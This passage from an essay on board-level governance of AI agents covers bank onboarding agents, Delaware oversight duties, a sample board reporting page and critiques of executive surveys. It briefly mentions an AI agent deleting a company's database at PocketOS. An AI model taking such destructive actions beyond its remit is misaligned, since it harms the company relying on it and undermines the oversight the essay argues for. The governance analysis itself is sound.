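
When agents produce the memo in an hour, there may be nobody who has read the documents from beginning to end. Somebody who spent ten days assembling the file would probably have known where it was weak. The early checkpoint helps because a reviewer can catch an extraction error before it ends up in a fluent paragraph, but only if she opens the documents at that stage.

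OCBC has since extended the approach with HELIOS, a platform it announced in July (OCBC, 2026). HELIOS lets the bank open private banking accounts in 15 business days, compared with an industry median of about six weeks. It completes most of the checks before a relationship manager approaches a prospective client, and it also generates sales leads. Early checks help because it is easier to reject a prospect before anyone at the bank has built a relationship with them. But a system that both finds and vets prospects needs a reviewer who isn't rewarded for the number of accounts opened.

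These figures come from the bank and measure speed. To test accuracy, the bank could take 50 old files in which compliance staff had found a serious discrepancy, run them through the agents, and give the resulting memos to reviewers who don't know the cases. It could then count how many of the discrepancies are still unnoticed when the reviewers sign.

### What directors owe under Delaware law

The reviewer answers for a memo, the senior manager answers for a business area, and directors answer for whether the company has a working way to learn about its serious risks. The best-known law on directors' responsibility comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

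*Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In approving a settlement, Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. Only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable. The state's Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank's weak controls against money laundering. Directors breach it if, in bad faith, they make no effort to set up a reporting system or consciously ignore the problems reported through it.

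Courts usually dismissed these claims early until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It did not decide whether the directors were liable.

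In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight too. For most officers the duty covers their own area, so a head of personnel must watch for personnel problems and report serious ones upwards. The duty applies to similar people to the Senior Managers regime, but it is harder to breach, because a Delaware officer must have acted in bad faith, whereas a British manager can be at fault for failing to take reasonable steps.

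An expensive mistake by an AI agent would almost certainly not be enough to make directors liable for failed oversight. In a 2022 decision about SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to break into its customers' systems, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors even though the board had reportedly gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The court distinguished between a business risk and a failure to prevent the company from breaking the law. On that reasoning, the board of a company whose agent deleted a database, as happened at PocketOS, would probably be safe from this kind of claim.

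A private bank's wealth agent is a more plausible basis for such a claim, because money-laundering checks are a legal duty and central to the business. Suppose the bank accepts criminals' money after its agents miss a series of discrepancies. If the directors had never arranged for reports on the agents' performance, shareholders could argue that there was no reporting system. If the directors had read for three consecutive quarters that reviewers were missing most of the planted errors, and had done nothing, shareholders could argue that they ignored a warning. If they had read the same reports and paid for more reviewers, the claim would probably fail, even if the extra reviewers came too late.

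These examples apply older cases to a new technology, and Delaware's courts do not appear to have decided such a case about an AI agent. The claim would also not compensate anyone the agent had harmed, because shareholders bring it on the company's behalf and any damages usually go to the company.

### Four decisions and one page

IMDA's illustration of how to divide duties leaves most of the daily work to other teams. Four decisions still belong with the leaders, because nobody lower down has the authority to make them for the whole organisation:

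- what agents may be used for, and what they may not
- how much residual risk the organisation accepts, including risk to people outside it
- how much to spend on people's time for review
- who can stop an agent, even when stopping it costs money

The third decision, how much human review to fund, is the easiest to overlook. A board that approves an agent on condition that people review its work has also committed to paying for the hours this takes. If it then cuts the compliance team, it has reduced oversight without deciding to.

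A board can make all four decisions from one page. The example below is for an invented private bank whose agents draft 600 wealth memos in a quarter, each of which needs 90 minutes of review.

| Subject | This quarter | Decision for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 40 of the 600 memos were for high-risk clients, which the policy forbids | Block these in software, or change the policy |
| Errors after approval | A separate team rechecked 50 random memos and found serious gaps in 3 | Accept this risk, reduce it or suspend use |
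| Reviewers' performance | Caught 42 of 60 planted errors, against a target of 54 | Suspend use until reviewers meet the target, or accept the shortfall until a set date |
| Reviewers' time | 900 hours needed, 650 available | Fund 250 more hours, or allow fewer memos |
| Stopping the agents | A Saturday drill took three hours because the only person with authority was travelling | Appoint a deputy |
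| Incidents and changes | Two incidents, with the first and final versions of each report attached; one supplier update, after which staff repeated the tests | Decide whether any incident needs an outside investigation |
| Disagreement | The head of compliance wants to suspend the agents, and the head of private banking does not | Choose, and record the reasons |

The table needs a sentence below it explaining the error figure. Three gaps in 50 memos is 6%, or about 36 memos in the quarter, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 17%. Directors who find that range too wide can fund a larger sample.

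Attaching both versions of an incident report would let directors see an edit like the one at Amazon, where a reference to AI was removed from a briefing before executives discussed it. Similarly, the row on disagreement would show directors that someone opposed a recommendation, which they often don't learn because managers usually settle their disputes before a board meeting.

The risk team should write the page, not the agent's owner, and internal auditors should check a few of its numbers. The page should also name the executive who answers for the agents. It creates a record of what directors knew, and some may worry that shareholders could use it as evidence against them. But having no reporting system is itself one of the two ways to breach the Delaware duty, and a director who reads bad news and acts on it has little to fear from the record.

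### What executives report about themselves

A survey IBM published in October 2026 suggests that many boards need something like this page. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that IBM surveyed more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East, and 80% said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Only 40% of the organisations affected cited a change to their governance policy in response.

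The 80% is less alarming than it sounds because the category was broad. It covered agent failures, data exposure, wrong decisions driven by AI, and AI security breaches. Only 35% of respondents were running agents in production, so many of the incidents must have involved other kinds of AI. The respondents were also senior executives themselves, so the incidents they knew about had often reached that level by definition.

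Of the respondents, 98% said that their organisation had formally assigned AI risk at board level. Yet when IBM asked which role was responsible for adverse outcomes from agents, the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer, came from 17%. IBM presents this as a lack of consensus. Companies do differ, but that doesn't prove confusion within them, because one bank may have clearly made its chief operating officer responsible and another its chief risk officer.

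Other answers are more worrying because they concern specific practices. Only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. Only 21% continuously monitored the AI risks of other companies they relied on, and 13% required independent assurance or certification from them. When deployment outpaced governance, 56% pressed ahead within agreed limits, and about a third waited. IBM sells software and consulting for governing AI, so it benefits if executives believe their governance is behind.

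In July 2024 the consultancy McKinsey, which like IBM sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries. Among those whose organisations used AI, 17% said that the board oversaw AI governance, and 28% said that the chief executive did. The gap between that 17% and IBM's 98% is probably partly due to the different samples and the two years between the surveys. But the wording also matters. It is much easier to agree with "formally assigned responsibility at board level" than with "overseen by the board", because a single line in a committee's terms of reference would satisfy the first.

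In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of the 118 financial firms that replied said they had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. The regulators have no product to sell, but firms may want to look well organised when a regulator asks, so the admission of partial understanding is the more believable answer. It also suggests that naming an accountable person may not be enough, because someone who doesn't understand a system will struggle to know which steps would be reasonable.

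The main problem with these surveys is that executives can report only the incidents they have heard about, and a larger sample would not solve it. With 3,200 answers, the random error is already less than two percentage points. A company with poor monitoring may honestly report no incidents while one with good monitoring reports several. An executive can also truthfully say that people review an agent's work without knowing whether those reviewers would catch a dangerous request. Anthropic's testers caught about one in seven such requests.

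An organisation can check in an afternoon who has the authority to stop an agent at six on a Friday evening. Someone from internal audit could put the question separately to the agent's owner, the engineer on call and a director, then ring whoever they name.
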